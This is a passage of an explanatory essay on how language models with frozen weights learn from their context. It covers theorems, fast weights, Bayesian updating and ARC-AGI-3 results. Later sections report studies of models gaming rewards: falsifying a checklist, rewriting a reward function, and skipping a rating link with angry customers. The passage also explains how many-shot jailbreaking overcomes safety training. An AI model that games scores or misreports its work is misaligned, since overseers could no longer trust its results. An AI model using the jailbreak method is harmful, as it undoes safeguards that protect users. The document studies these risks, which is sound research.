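Many other matrices would reproduce the output for x. Dherin and colleagues choose the one with the smallest entries overall. This choice also leaves W's effect unchanged on every input at right angles to A(x). Real transformer blocks also add the attention layer's output directly to their final result, so the theorem for them includes a second correction, to a bias (a constant added to a layer's output).

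Dherin and colleagues call the update implicit because it is "never directly computed". The hardware multiplies 5 by 3, and the number 7.5 never appears. The update also depends on x, so the next token needs a different ΔW, and in general no single edited copy of the model is equivalent to the model with its context. They could approximate such a copy for a small, single-block model by fitting one fixed change to up to 100 queries.

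They also write the process as gradient descent. If the model reads the context one token at a time, the formula gives a series of matrices W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on, and each can be written as

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ − h∇Lᵢ(Wᵢ), with h = 1/‖A(x)‖²

They acknowledge that this form is a matter of algebra. Any series of additions, such as the monthly balances of a savings account, can be written as gradient descent if we can choose a new loss Lᵢ at every step. The size of each step does have some meaning, because it measures how much the next token changes the attention layer's output. With linear attention and suitable weights, the steps also become the least-squares steps of von Oswald and colleagues.

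The theorem holds for any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network, which has learned nothing useful to do with its context. The theorem alone is therefore not evidence that a model learns from context. In a more informative experiment, they trained a transformer on regression tasks and compared the implicit updates with real fine-tuning, which changed the weights by gradient descent on the same examples. Both reduced the error on new queries at a similar rate, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions.

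The original theorem did not quite apply to the blocks in current models. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, December 2025) extends it to every token position, to every block in the stack, and to blocks that rescale their inputs with layer normalisation. Innocenti and Achour checked the result on a five-layer transformer they trained on linear regression. The extended theorem still covers only one step of token generation.

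A month earlier, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, had proved a similar result for the designs of several open language models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. They asked Gemma 3 for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. For each token of the answer, they computed a new set of weights and ran the changed model without the prompt. At 32-bit precision, the changed model produced the same tokens as the original model with the prompt. At the lower precision common in practice, 87.5% of tokens matched, and all of them did with a more stable formula. To find the new weights, their algorithm must first run the original model on the full prompt and record the activations that the changed model must reproduce. Goldwaser and colleagues add that the equivalence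 does not imply that a transformer executes such a learning algorithm.

These theorems still matter to someone who relies on frozen weights, because for any single prediction, a context can have the same effect as changing the weights in every block. Unchanged weights alone therefore put little limit on the model's behaviour. However, while the theorems match each context to a weight change, they give no reason to think that every weight change has a matching context. Freezing the weights still rules out any change that no prompt can imitate.

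### Weights that change as the model reads

Linear attention can do its sums in either of two orders. It can compare the query with each key and then add up the values, as above, or it can first combine all the keys and values into one matrix S and then apply S to the query:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

outputₜ = Sₜqₜ

The two forms give identical results. In the second form, S is the weight matrix of a small linear network, and the layer updates it at every token. In the example, S is a single number that goes from 0 to 0.4 to 2. Researchers call the entries of S fast weights. The matrices that produce the keys, values and queries are the slow weights, which change only during ordinary training. The idea dates from the early 1990s, and *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) connected it to transformers. S stays the same size however long the text is, whereas standard attention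 stores more keys and values with every token.

Simply adding each new pair to S has a drawback, because S keeps growing when the same pairs come round again. The delta rule, an error-correcting rule from 1960, first checks what S already predicts for the new key and adds only the difference:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + β(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

β is a step size. An architecture called DeltaNet uses this rule and computes β afresh for each token. With β fixed at 0.2, and the same step size in the additive rule, the two rules give these values of S on the example:

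| Pair just read | Additive rule | Delta rule |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (2, 4) | 2.0 | 1.68 |
| (1, 2) again | 2.4 | 1.744 |
| (2, 4) again | 4.0 | 1.949 |

The correct value is 2. The delta rule approaches it, while the additive rule passes it and ends up predicting 12 for the query 3. The delta rule is also how the activation s was updated in the example of Cotter and Conwell's theorem, so a DeltaNet layer is a deliberately designed fixed-weight learner. Irie and Gershman report that the delta rule consistently does better than the additive rule, in language modelling and elsewhere. Other recent architectures, such as Mamba2, shrink S a little at each token so that old information fades.

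Test-time training goes further and takes gradient steps on part of the network while it is in use. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that keeps training on the text it reads. As in ordinary training, it predicts the next token and adjusts weights to reduce the error. It takes one step for about every thousand tokens, and ordinary attention over the latest 8,000 tokens lets it use text it has not yet trained on. Only feedforward layers in the last quarter of the blocks change, and each of those blocks also has a second feedforward layer that stays fixed to protect what the model learned before release. At 3 billion parameters, the model used long texts as well as one with full attention, and it was 2.7 times faster at 128,000 tokens.

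This design repeats step 4 of the bank's loop on a small scale. Once the model has generated enough tokens to fill a batch, it takes a gradient step on them too, so it trains on its own answers. In a conversation, the batches would also include the person's replies, and the weights would move to fit text that the model's earlier answers had influenced. The drift that retraining caused in the bank oracle could then happen within a single conversation.

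A separate training phase before release sets the starting weights so that the total loss over a sequence is low. This objective can reward the model for influencing the text it later has to predict. Tandon and colleagues used existing text, which the model's predictions could not affect, but if a developer ran the same phase on live conversations, training could reward that influence.

What "frozen" means therefore depends on the architecture. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) and *GradLev* (2026) both call only the slow weights "fixed" and let the fast ones change during use. If weights are the numbers that training sets, then S in a DeltaNet is an activation, since it starts from zero with every new text, and the model is frozen in the ordinary sense. Tandon and colleagues update feedforward layers, which are weights, so their model is not frozen. According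 to *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026), another recent method also updates the model's existing feedforward weights.

The two cases are hard to separate because the same mathematics describes both. Tandon and colleagues explain that one type of test-time-training layer becomes a DeltaNet if the small model inside it is linear. It becomes linear attention if it also computes every error from the small model's starting weights, as in the additive column of the table.

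For an oracle's designer, what the scaffold keeps when a text ends matters more than whether weights change while the model processes it. If the scaffold restores the starting weights each time, the output is still a fixed function f(θ, c) of those weights and the context, even though some weights changed along the way. A developer who compared the stored weights before and after a month of use would find no difference. If the scaffold instead saves the changed weights and loads them for the next user, the system is learning from its deployment in the full sense.

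### What the proofs leave open

Of these theorems, one by Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Agentic In-Context Learning*, comes closest to the interaction loop. Their learner chooses an action, receives a result, updates its internal state and chooses again, so its choices determine what evidence it sees next, as a search query determines which page comes back. They prove that for any such learner that meets certain smoothness conditions, and for any fixed number of turns, some transformer with frozen weights makes almost the same choices. The theorem also covers reinforcement learning methods. The number of layers may have to grow in proportion to the number of turns, and the proof constructs the weights instead of finding them in an existing model.

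Proofs of capacity like this one are common. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) constructs a fixed transformer that can run a "virtual" neural network whose weights are written in the prompt. Hu and colleagues, in work that *DeepThink* (2026) summarises, built fixed-weight attention models that can run any algorithm from a finite library, with the prompt determining which one. Even random weights are enough for some purposes. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that one attention layer with random weights can approximate a broad class of functions if it receives the right prompt, which here is a list of vectors rather than words. In *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (2024), Williams, Ryoo and colleagues froze a network's random weights and tuned only the constants added to its units.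 The network did about as well as a fully trained one on most of seven image tasks.

In the last two cases, though, most of the learning happens outside the network. Someone has to find the right vectors by solving equations that depend on the network's weights, or find the right constants by training. The attention layer of von Oswald and colleagues, by contrast, receives raw examples and fits the line itself. Only this ability to learn from raw examples would let a frozen model adapt to a user who is not trying to program it.

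We also can't infer what a particular trained model does from its capacity, and comparing its behaviour with that of candidate algorithms helps only to a limited extent. After the first pair in the table, the additive rule and the delta rule both give 0.4, so a test that stopped there could not distinguish them. Wu and colleagues therefore search for interaction histories on which the candidate algorithms disagree most and test the model on those. This identifies the closest candidate on their list but, as they point out, not a unique algorithm inside the network.

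Examining a network's internals can help identify the rule it uses, as it did when von Oswald and colleagues compared the weights directly, but the answer can differ between networks. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) describes a study of a 12-layer transformer trained on a similar regression task. The researchers read a prediction out of each layer and compared these predictions with the successive steps of known algorithms. The predictions were closer to Newton's iteration, a different method for reaching the least-squares solution, than to gradient descent. If the rule varies this much between networks that only fit linear functions, the proofs are a poor guide to what a chatbot does with a long conversation.

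## How much a conversation changes a language model

Language models train on text from many kinds of source, such as exam papers, court opinions and arguments between strangers. The same opening words can continue differently in each, so a model predicts better if it can tell which kind it is reading. Many researchers explain in-context learning this way, proposing that training leaves the model with a stock of situations it can handle and that the context is evidence about which one it is in. They call this account Bayesian, after Bayes' rule for updating probabilities on evidence. If they are right, how much a conversation can change a model depends on how probable each situation was before the conversation.

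### Two runs in the context

Suppose training has left the bank oracle with two possibilities. The first is that high forecasts cause runs, and a run follows 99% of high forecasts. The second is that depositors ignore forecasts, and a run follows 5% of high forecasts. At the start of the conversation, the first possibility has a probability of 1%, which is odds of 1 to 99.

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by how much better one possibility predicted the outcome than the other did. A run after a high forecast is 0.99/0.05 = 19.8 times as probable if high forecasts cause runs. One such run changes the odds from 1:99 to 1:5, a probability of about 17%. Another changes them to 3.96:1, or about 80%. To predict the next outcome, the oracle averages 99% and 5%, weighted by the current probabilities:

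| Runs after high forecasts so far | Probability that high forecasts cause runs | Predicted chance of a run after the next one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5.9% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 20.7% |
| 2 | 79.8% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 98.7% | 97.8% |

The weights are the same in every row. The probability can also fall quickly, because a high forecast with no run after it divides the odds by 95. If that happens after two runs, the probability drops from 80% to 4%.

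The jump to 80% assumes only two possible explanations. High forecasts might also precede runs because the oracle is good at spotting weak banks. Suppose this explanation starts at 10% and predicts a run after 90% of high forecasts, while the causal explanation still starts at 1%. Two runs then raise the causal explanation to only about 11%, and the oracle assigns most of the probability to being a good forecaster. Further runs hardly help to separate the two explanations, since both predict them. Seeing what happens to similar banks when the oracle announces a low forecast would help more.

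### Do real models update like this?

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this arithmetic into a general formula. After n examples of the same kind, the probability that the model gives to another one is

p(n) = (ρ₁P₁^(Kn+1) + ρ₂P₂^(Kn+1)) / (ρ₁P₁^(Kn) + ρ₂P₂^(Kn))

ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the starting probabilities of the two situations, and P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that each situation gives to the example. K measures how much updating one example causes, since a long example can be more informative than a short one. With K = 1 and the bank's numbers, the formula produces the last column of the table.

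To test the Bayesian formula, the researchers trained small transformers on text from five artificial text generators, each used equally often. They then fitted the formula to the first 5% of each learning curve and predicted the rest. The typical error was about 5% of the average value, compared with 6% for the best of three non-Bayesian formulas. The inferred starting probabilities were also roughly equal, matching how often each generator was used. But when the researchers fitted whole curves, all four formulas did about equally well, so a good fit is only weak evidence that the network does anything Bayesian internally.

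A stricter test is the martingale condition, which says that a Bayesian forecaster cannot expect its estimate to move in a particular direction. Before any outcomes arrive, the oracle puts the chance of a run at 5.9%. That figure will rise to 20.7% if there is a run and fall to 5.0% if there isn't, and the average of the two, weighted by their chances, is 5.9%. According to *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), Falck and colleagues found in 2024 that language models violate this condition. The Bayesian account is therefore better as an approximation than as an exact description.

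A much simpler mechanism can produce some of the same behaviour. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes pairs of attention heads that continue repeated patterns. One head copies information about the previous token into each token. The other, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a transcript twice contains "high forecast" followed by "run", such heads will make "run" more likely after the next "high forecast". They don't need a representation of depositors to do this, and they work even on sequences of random tokens.

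Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by subtracting a model's loss on the 50th token of a text from its loss on the 500th, averaged over many texts. Loss is high when the model gave the actual token a low probability, so a negative score means the model predicts better later in the text. In transformers with more than one layer, the score improved suddenly early in training, when induction heads formed. Disabling these heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. The evidence for large models was mostly correlational, and the researchers called their overall case preliminary.

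How in-context learning works is still an open question. In November 2026, *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* listed Bayesian inference, induction heads and implicit learning algorithms, such as the gradient-descent constructions, as separate explanations. Some of these explanations may be compatible. Bayes' rule describes what a good learner should predict, and an induction head is a mechanism that could help produce those predictions.

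### Recognising a task or learning a new one

If a conversation only tells the model which familiar situation it is in, frozen weights firmly limit what it can learn. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) gave an influential argument for this view. It proved that a model with fixed weights can pick up a task from a moderate number of examples if its training text was a mixture of distinguishable tasks that included this one. The proof also assumes that every task in the mixture has some minimum probability. This is necessary because Bayes' rule multiplies prior probabilities, so if the causal possibility had started at zero, no number of runs would have raised it.

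"Prompt Programming for Large Language Models" (2021) concluded that in-context learning is more a matter of identifying a task than learning it. Experiments from 2022 seemed to support this. When researchers replaced the correct labels in a prompt's examples with random ones, performance barely fell. If the model had been learning the task from those labels, random labels should have made its answers much worse.

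That result is less surprising for a task the model already knows, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones, where a few examples mainly show the answer format. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) separates these effects by measuring how many bits a context saves on later questions. In the bank example, two earlier runs raise the oracle's predicted probability of another run from 5.9% to 80%. If that run happens, the oracle's surprise is 0.3 bits instead of about 4.1, so the earlier runs save about 3.8 bits. On average, the saving equals what the context reveals about the question, plus a general correction to the model's expectations about outputs, minus what the model fails to extract. A context that reveals nothing about the question can still provide the general correction, and random labels could help in the same way.

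Akata and colleagues used a task in which the format reveals much less. They generated random functions of one to four variables, so the models could not have seen those functions in training. They showed each model up to 49 pairs of inputs and noisy outputs, then asked for the output at a new input. They compared the models with two benchmarks. The weak one was a rule that returns the output of the closest input seen so far. The strong one was Gaussian-process regression, a statistical method that they gave the correct assumptions about how the functions were generated. Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters did far better than the closest-input rule, and with more examples their errors approached those of Gaussian-process regression.

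The models still had expectations of their own. On functions of one variable, their answers best fitted the assumption that functions are rough and unpredictable, although Akata and colleagues note that their measure is somewhat biased towards rough functions. Fine-tuning on smooth functions shifted these expectations. Akata and colleagues also say it is unclear whether the findings carry over to more natural settings, such as an exchange with a user.

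The dispute is therefore partly about words. A model's prior can cover a continuous range of functions instead of a list of tasks. If the model finds a function in that range that it has never seen, it has both identified something and learned something. The bank oracle's training need not include the exact way its depositors behave, as long as the oracle can represent that kind of behaviour and gives it some probability.

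### Drift over long conversations

After the main training, developers usually train a model further to make it helpful and to suppress harmful answers. Arora and colleagues tested whether this removes an unwanted behaviour or only makes it less probable at the start. They used many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that puts a long series of invented exchanges in the prompt, each showing an assistant complying with a harmful request. They compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after the further training and found that the training had made harmful behaviour less probable at the start but had not reduced the model's ability to pick it up from the context.

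The bank's arithmetic shows why this is a problem. If further training cuts a behaviour's starting probability from 1% to 0.01%, and each example in the context multiplies its odds by 19.8, three examples bring the probability to 44% and a fourth brings it to 94%. Two extra examples are more than enough to undo the hundredfold cut. Real examples are usually weaker evidence, so an attacker needs more of them, but a long context has room for more. In the small artificial models, heavier training did eventually suppress the unwanted tasks themselves, though larger models needed more of it.

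An ordinary conversation could have a milder effect of the same kind. If the model has already given in to a user several times, the transcript is evidence that the assistant in this conversation gives in. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, as parts of the model's safety training degrade. Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic had warned in 2022 that in-context learning makes it harder to anticipate how a model will behave after a long context. Context rot, which Anthropic also warns about, can make a model less accurate late in a conversation.

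This weakens one reason for freezing an oracle, which is to make it behave in use as it did in testing. A test with short prompts measures the model's probabilities near the start of a conversation. It is much weaker evidence of how the same weights will respond at the two-hundredth turn, to a context that nobody tested.

### What limits learning from the context

The most obvious limit is space. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a model that defends itself against a series of attacks, with feedback on each attack added to its instructions. When the instructions exceed 20,000 tokens, the program deletes the oldest feedback until they fit. If the bank oracle's scaffold deleted the records of the two runs in the same way, the oracle's estimate of the probability that high forecasts cause runs would drop from 80% back to 1%.

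Models also make uneven use of the text they do have. Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, measured how well a small Qwen3 model predicts the next token in 20 books. Its average loss was 3.091 when it could see up to 32,000 tokens and 3.093 when it could see only the latest 2,000, so the more distant text barely helped. But distant text matters a lot when a question depends on a particular detail in it. A larger Qwen model, tested on finding information planted in a text of about 4,000 tokens, scored 87% with the whole text and 40% with only the last 2,000 tokens. If a user mentioned their job an hour ago, that detail may therefore have no effect on most of a model's replies but a large effect on the few where it is relevant.

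A strong prior slows learning, but clear evidence can overcome it quickly. If the oracle starts with a one-in-a-million probability that its forecasts cause runs, five runs in a row still raise that probability above 50%. Weak evidence is a bigger obstacle. Suppose high forecasts only raise the chance of a run from 5% to 10%. Each run then doubles the odds that forecasts have this effect, and each high forecast without a run lowers them by about 5%. Starting from a probability of 1%, it takes around 220 high forecasts, on average, to reach even odds. A frozen oracle can therefore learn about a dramatic effect on its readers within one conversation, but a subtle effect may require more evidence than the context can hold.

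### Facts in the context and facts in the weights

For specific facts, Saka found that models learn better from context than from changes to their weights, nearly the reverse of what one might expect. The experiments updated part of a network by ordinary next-token training, the simplest way for a deployed model to learn from what it reads. One gradient step after every 128 tokens did reduce the loss on the rest of a book by 5 to 8% in models with standard attention. In models that mostly use a form of DeltaNet, the reduction was under 1%, apparently because their fast weights already adapt to the text.

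The improvement came from the style and vocabulary of the text rather than its content. On the planted-information test, the larger model scored 40% when given only the end of the text, and 38% when its weights had also been updated on the whole text.

Saka then wrote 100 individual facts into the larger model's weights, with 20 training passes for each. The model could complete the training sentences perfectly, but it answered 30% of questions in chat format correctly, compared with 80% when the fact was in the prompt. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) also distinguishes repeating a newly trained fact from reasoning with it. Writing 30 facts into a smaller model this way lowered its score on school mathematics problems from 86.5% to 48.5%. Most of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but about 14 points came from worse reasoning.

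Another way of changing the weights worked well. The model first judged new cases with a rule in its prompt, and Saka then trained it to make the same judgements without the rule. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, two models scored 0.83 and 0.88 after this training, compared with 0.84 and 0.88 when the rule was in the prompt. They did no worse at mathematics. So the weights can store what a model learned in a conversation, but in this experiment the model had to learn it from the context first.

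These results come from simple weight updates to models that had not been trained beforehand to use them. Models with that training, such as the one by Tandon and colleagues, can retrieve more from their changed weights. Still, freezing an oracle's weights to stop it from learning particular facts about its users blocks only the less effective way for it to learn them.

### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

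The most demanding recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games by the ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so a player has to act, watch what changes, and work out the rules and the goal. They require only very basic knowledge, so it is hard to do well by recalling facts. Models released in the spring of 2026 could hardly play them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

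By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had nearly solved the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two scaffolds for running the model. The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories. At the maximum reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 98.6% with the other. At the low setting, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. The weights were the same throughout, so the difference came from what the scaffold passed on.

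OpenAI had seen the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and compressing the history let the model finish all six levels of one game. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of that game.

Astra also learned from less experience than people did. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and its human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the fuller record, Astra used fewer actions than this on 96% of levels. Its notes contained the rules of each game in a compact notation that it had made up. This is hard to describe as merely recognising a known task, although the model presumably built the rules from familiar ideas, such as objects and positions.

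ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, all from November 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports lower scores with the standard scaffold and a different order, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent using an openly available model that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard with no training on the test games. The agent tests hypotheses in short bursts of actions and records in files which rules it has confirmed or ruled out.

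The games are easier to learn from than most conversations. ARC Prize points out that their goals are closed-ended and their rules are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A player can also try an action dozens of times in a few minutes. Depositors and chatbot users react differently from day to day, and a question-answering system may never receive data on their reactions.

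### Where frozen models still cannot learn on the job

The strongest models can now learn on the job within a single episode, even with frozen weights. Critics sometimes say that such learning is impossible, which is closer to the truth for weaker models. ARC Prize gives Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October 2026, a score of 2.82%, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 5.81% in the same month. The ability to learn from context depends on the weights, so a model that lacks it cannot gain it during a conversation.

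The claim also holds for every model once the scaffold wipes the context. Astra starts its next session without anything it learned about the games it has just mastered, and the bank oracle returns to 1%, whereas a person in the same job would improve over the years.

A frozen model also doesn't combine what it learns in separate conversations. Suppose a thousand regulators each consult the oracle, and each reports one high forecast followed by a run. In each conversation, the probability that high forecasts cause runs rises to 17%. Anyone who read all thousand transcripts would be sure that the forecasts and the runs were connected, but no copy of the oracle has access to them unless the scaffold passes them on. Some developers have begun to do that. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested agents with frozen weights that write a rule into a shared store after failing at a task and look it up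 on later attempts. These agents solved tasks more reliably than the same model without the store.

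## Learning from rewards and feedback shown in the context

So far, the bank oracle's context has recorded what happened to the banks, but it can also record how well the oracle did. Suppose a supervisor gives each forecast a mark out of ten, and the scaffold pastes the old forecasts and their marks into the next question. The oracle then has a list of its own attempts and the reward for each, as an ordinary reinforcement learner does. If it uses the list to earn better marks without any change to its weights, it is doing in-context reinforcement learning.

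### One attempt at a time

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, describe the process with a short formula. Let q be the question, τᵢ the model's i-th attempt and rᵢ its reward. Before attempt t, the context contains q and the history

Cₜ = ((τ₁, r₁), …, (τₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁))

and the model draws its next attempt from π_θ(· | q, Cₜ). The symbol π stands for the policy, which gives the probability of each possible answer. One round goes like this:

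1. The model answers q, with no history in its context.
2. A program or a person gives the answer a reward, r₁.
3. The scaffold appends the answer and the reward to the context.
4. The model answers q again, now from π_θ(· | q, C₂).

θ is the same in steps 1 and 4, but the policy can differ because C has grown. In ordinary reinforcement learning, step 3 would instead be a change to θ that makes well-rewarded answers more probable.

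Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish this kind of learning from other in-context learning by where the examples come from. Somebody else usually supplies them, but here the model produced them itself. Its early choices therefore limit what it can learn, because the history doesn't show what reward an untried answer would have received.

In 2016, researchers used ordinary reinforcement learning to train networks on many different tasks, an approach called meta-reinforcement learning. The trained networks could then adapt to a new task with their weights frozen. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, algorithm distillation (2022). This method trains a transformer to continue the complete learning histories of a reinforcement learning program, from its first poor attempts to its later good ones. Because the attempts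 improve over time, a transformer that continues the histories well has to produce better attempts too.

In *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026) find the 2016 result more surprising because the networks in meta-reinforcement learning only had to choose good actions, while a network that imitates a learning program can be expected to behave like one. They add that general language models can do something similar. For example, Song and colleagues gave such models numerical rewards over several rounds of prompting and saw consistent improvement.

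### Reasoning steps as learning steps

Xie and colleagues also prove that a transformer can carry out temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, by writing out its reasoning. The method estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. It corrects each estimate using the estimate for the next situation, without waiting for the final outcome.

Suppose a predictor estimates a bank's future losses at $0 when depositors are nervous and $10 million when there is a queue outside. A queue then forms at a bank with nervous depositors, but the bank has not lost any money yet. If future losses count for 90% of their value, the better estimate for the nervous bank is 0 + 0.9 × $10 million = $9 million. With a step size of one half, the predictor moves its estimate halfway to that figure, from $0 to $4.5 million.

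For many situations at once, the update is

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ + (α/n) Σⱼ (Rⱼ₊₁ + γxⱼ₊₁·wₖ − xⱼ·wₖ)xⱼ

Here xⱼ is a list of numbers describing situation j, Rⱼ₊₁ is the reward that followed, n is the number of recorded steps, α is the step size, and γ is the discount (0.9 in the example). The estimate for situation j is xⱼ·wₖ. The coefficients w are text in the context, so they can change while θ stays fixed.

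Xie and colleagues construct a single layer of linear attention that takes the record and wₖ as input and outputs exactly wₖ₊₁. The model appends this output to its context and runs again, so k steps of reasoning perform k updates. Each step shrinks the error by a roughly constant factor until it reaches a floor that depends on the length of the record. Longer reasoning therefore makes better use of the same feedback, but it can't reduce the error below the floor when there is too little feedback.

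They also prove that these weights minimise a suitable training loss, and in small experiments training found them. The architecture is simplified, as in the proofs that attention can perform gradient descent, and here the record also has to be in a special format. The theorem covers only policy evaluation, which means estimating how well a fixed way of behaving will do, and not the harder problem of finding a better way to behave.

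### Scores that rise while the work gets worse

Reward hacking means raising a score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes hacking during training from hacking during use, when the parameters are fixed but the outputs adapt to feedback over several turns. Hacking during use is called in-context reward hacking, and several experiments from 2024 demonstrated it.

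In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a language model revise 23 college application essays. One copy of the model judged each essay, giving comments and a score from 1 to 10, and another copy rewrote the essay in response. After five rounds, people with a background in the humanities scored the essays using the same rubric. No one saw more than one version of the same essay.

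When GPT-3.5 played both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The two sets of scores agreed closely only on grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4 the gap was smaller, and the human scores were rising again by the end.

The judge's inflated scores depended on the conversation history. When the researchers showed each essay to a fresh copy of the judge with no history, its scores stayed close to the human ones. This suggests that the author had not learned to fool the judge. The inflation appeared when the author and the judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and the gap was no longer statistically significant when the numbers differed. The judge's standards may have drifted along with the essays. If so, someone who has spent an hour revising a forecast with an oracle may also judge the final version poorly.

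The paper also summarises an experiment by another group, led by Alexander Pan, in which a model repeatedly revised tweets to get more engagement from simulated readers. Engagement rose, but the tweets also became more toxic. Here the score measured engagement as intended but did not account for this harmful side effect.

### What reflection found that 10,000 attempts did not

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI models on tasks that rewarded dishonesty. In one, the user has started an expensive experiment and asks whether everything on a checklist was done beforehand. The model was responsible for some of the items and hasn't done them. The program gives a reward of 1 if the model reports the checklist as complete and −1 otherwise. In the hardest version, the model has to falsify the checklist itself to earn the reward. After a failed attempt,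 the program showed the model its reward, prompted it to reflect on how to do better, and let it try again in the same context.

In 10,000 single attempts at the hardest version, gpt-4o-mini never falsified the checklist. When it could see its reward and reflect, it falsified it in 2% of 512 runs. Stronger models did so more often and after fewer reflections, in up to 97% of runs. In single attempts, however, gpt-4o had falsified it only about 0.2% of the time.

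A few rounds of feedback brought out behaviour that 10,000 single-prompt tests had missed, so the zero matters as much as the 97% to anyone relying on frozen weights.

High reward on these tasks required gaming, because an honest answer always got a low reward and the program repeatedly prompted the model to improve. The 97% is therefore not an estimate of how often these models cheat in ordinary use. McKee-Reid and colleagues also point out that the models were not always scheming. Some tried to be helpful by doing the unfinished items, even though the instructions said it was too late.

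On a separate task, a model could get a high reward only by changing the function that computed it. Neither gpt-4o nor gpt-4o-mini, the only models tested on that task, did this without training. After gpt-4o-mini was fine-tuned on the highly rewarded answers it had found through reflection on other tasks, it changed the reward function in two of three training runs, though very rarely. Fine-tuning on answers from single attempts never had this effect. Freezing the weights would have prevented the fine-tuning that made behaviour that began in the context part of the model.

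### What later models do

In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (February 2026) tested whether newer models stand by a correct answer when some of the feedback is wrong. They took 184 programming problems and swapped the expected results of two tests in each, so no correct program could pass those two. The model wrote a program, then revised it up to eight times, seeing one failing test before each revision. Hidden, correct tests measured the real quality of each version.

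All six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, got worse as they revised their programs. The largest drop usually came at the first revision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse, although revising steadily improved its programs when all the tests were correct. GPT-5 changed its program to satisfy a wrong test, then often changed it back when a correct one appeared.

Models often decided that they had misunderstood the problem and solved a different one. They seldom just wrote the wrong answer into the program as a special case. Ziru Chen and colleagues count solving a different problem as in-context reward hacking, but it could equally be misplaced trust. Treating a wrong test as correct is the same mistake as accepting a false claim from a confident user, and a model can make either mistake without aiming for a high score.

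Training changed this behaviour a great deal. Reinforcement learning on correct feedback raised the number of such errors in a small Qwen3 model from 229 to 855. Adding misleading feedback to the training data cut the number to 85, and the model's programs then improved slightly over eight revisions instead of getting worse. However, the model also became a little too reluctant to accept good feedback on new problems. How a frozen model reacts to feedback therefore depends heavily on the feedback used to train it.

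Some models try to get a high score before they have received any reward in the context. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests models in eight situations where they can score well by doing something nobody wanted. In one, a customer service assistant is told to send a rating link at the end of every conversation, and the paper measures how much more often it leaves out the link with an angry customer than with a friendly one. Every frontier model tested gamed its task at least sometimes in most of the eight situations. In four pairs of related models, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. An explicit instruction not to exploit the loophole reduced the rate a lot but not to zero.

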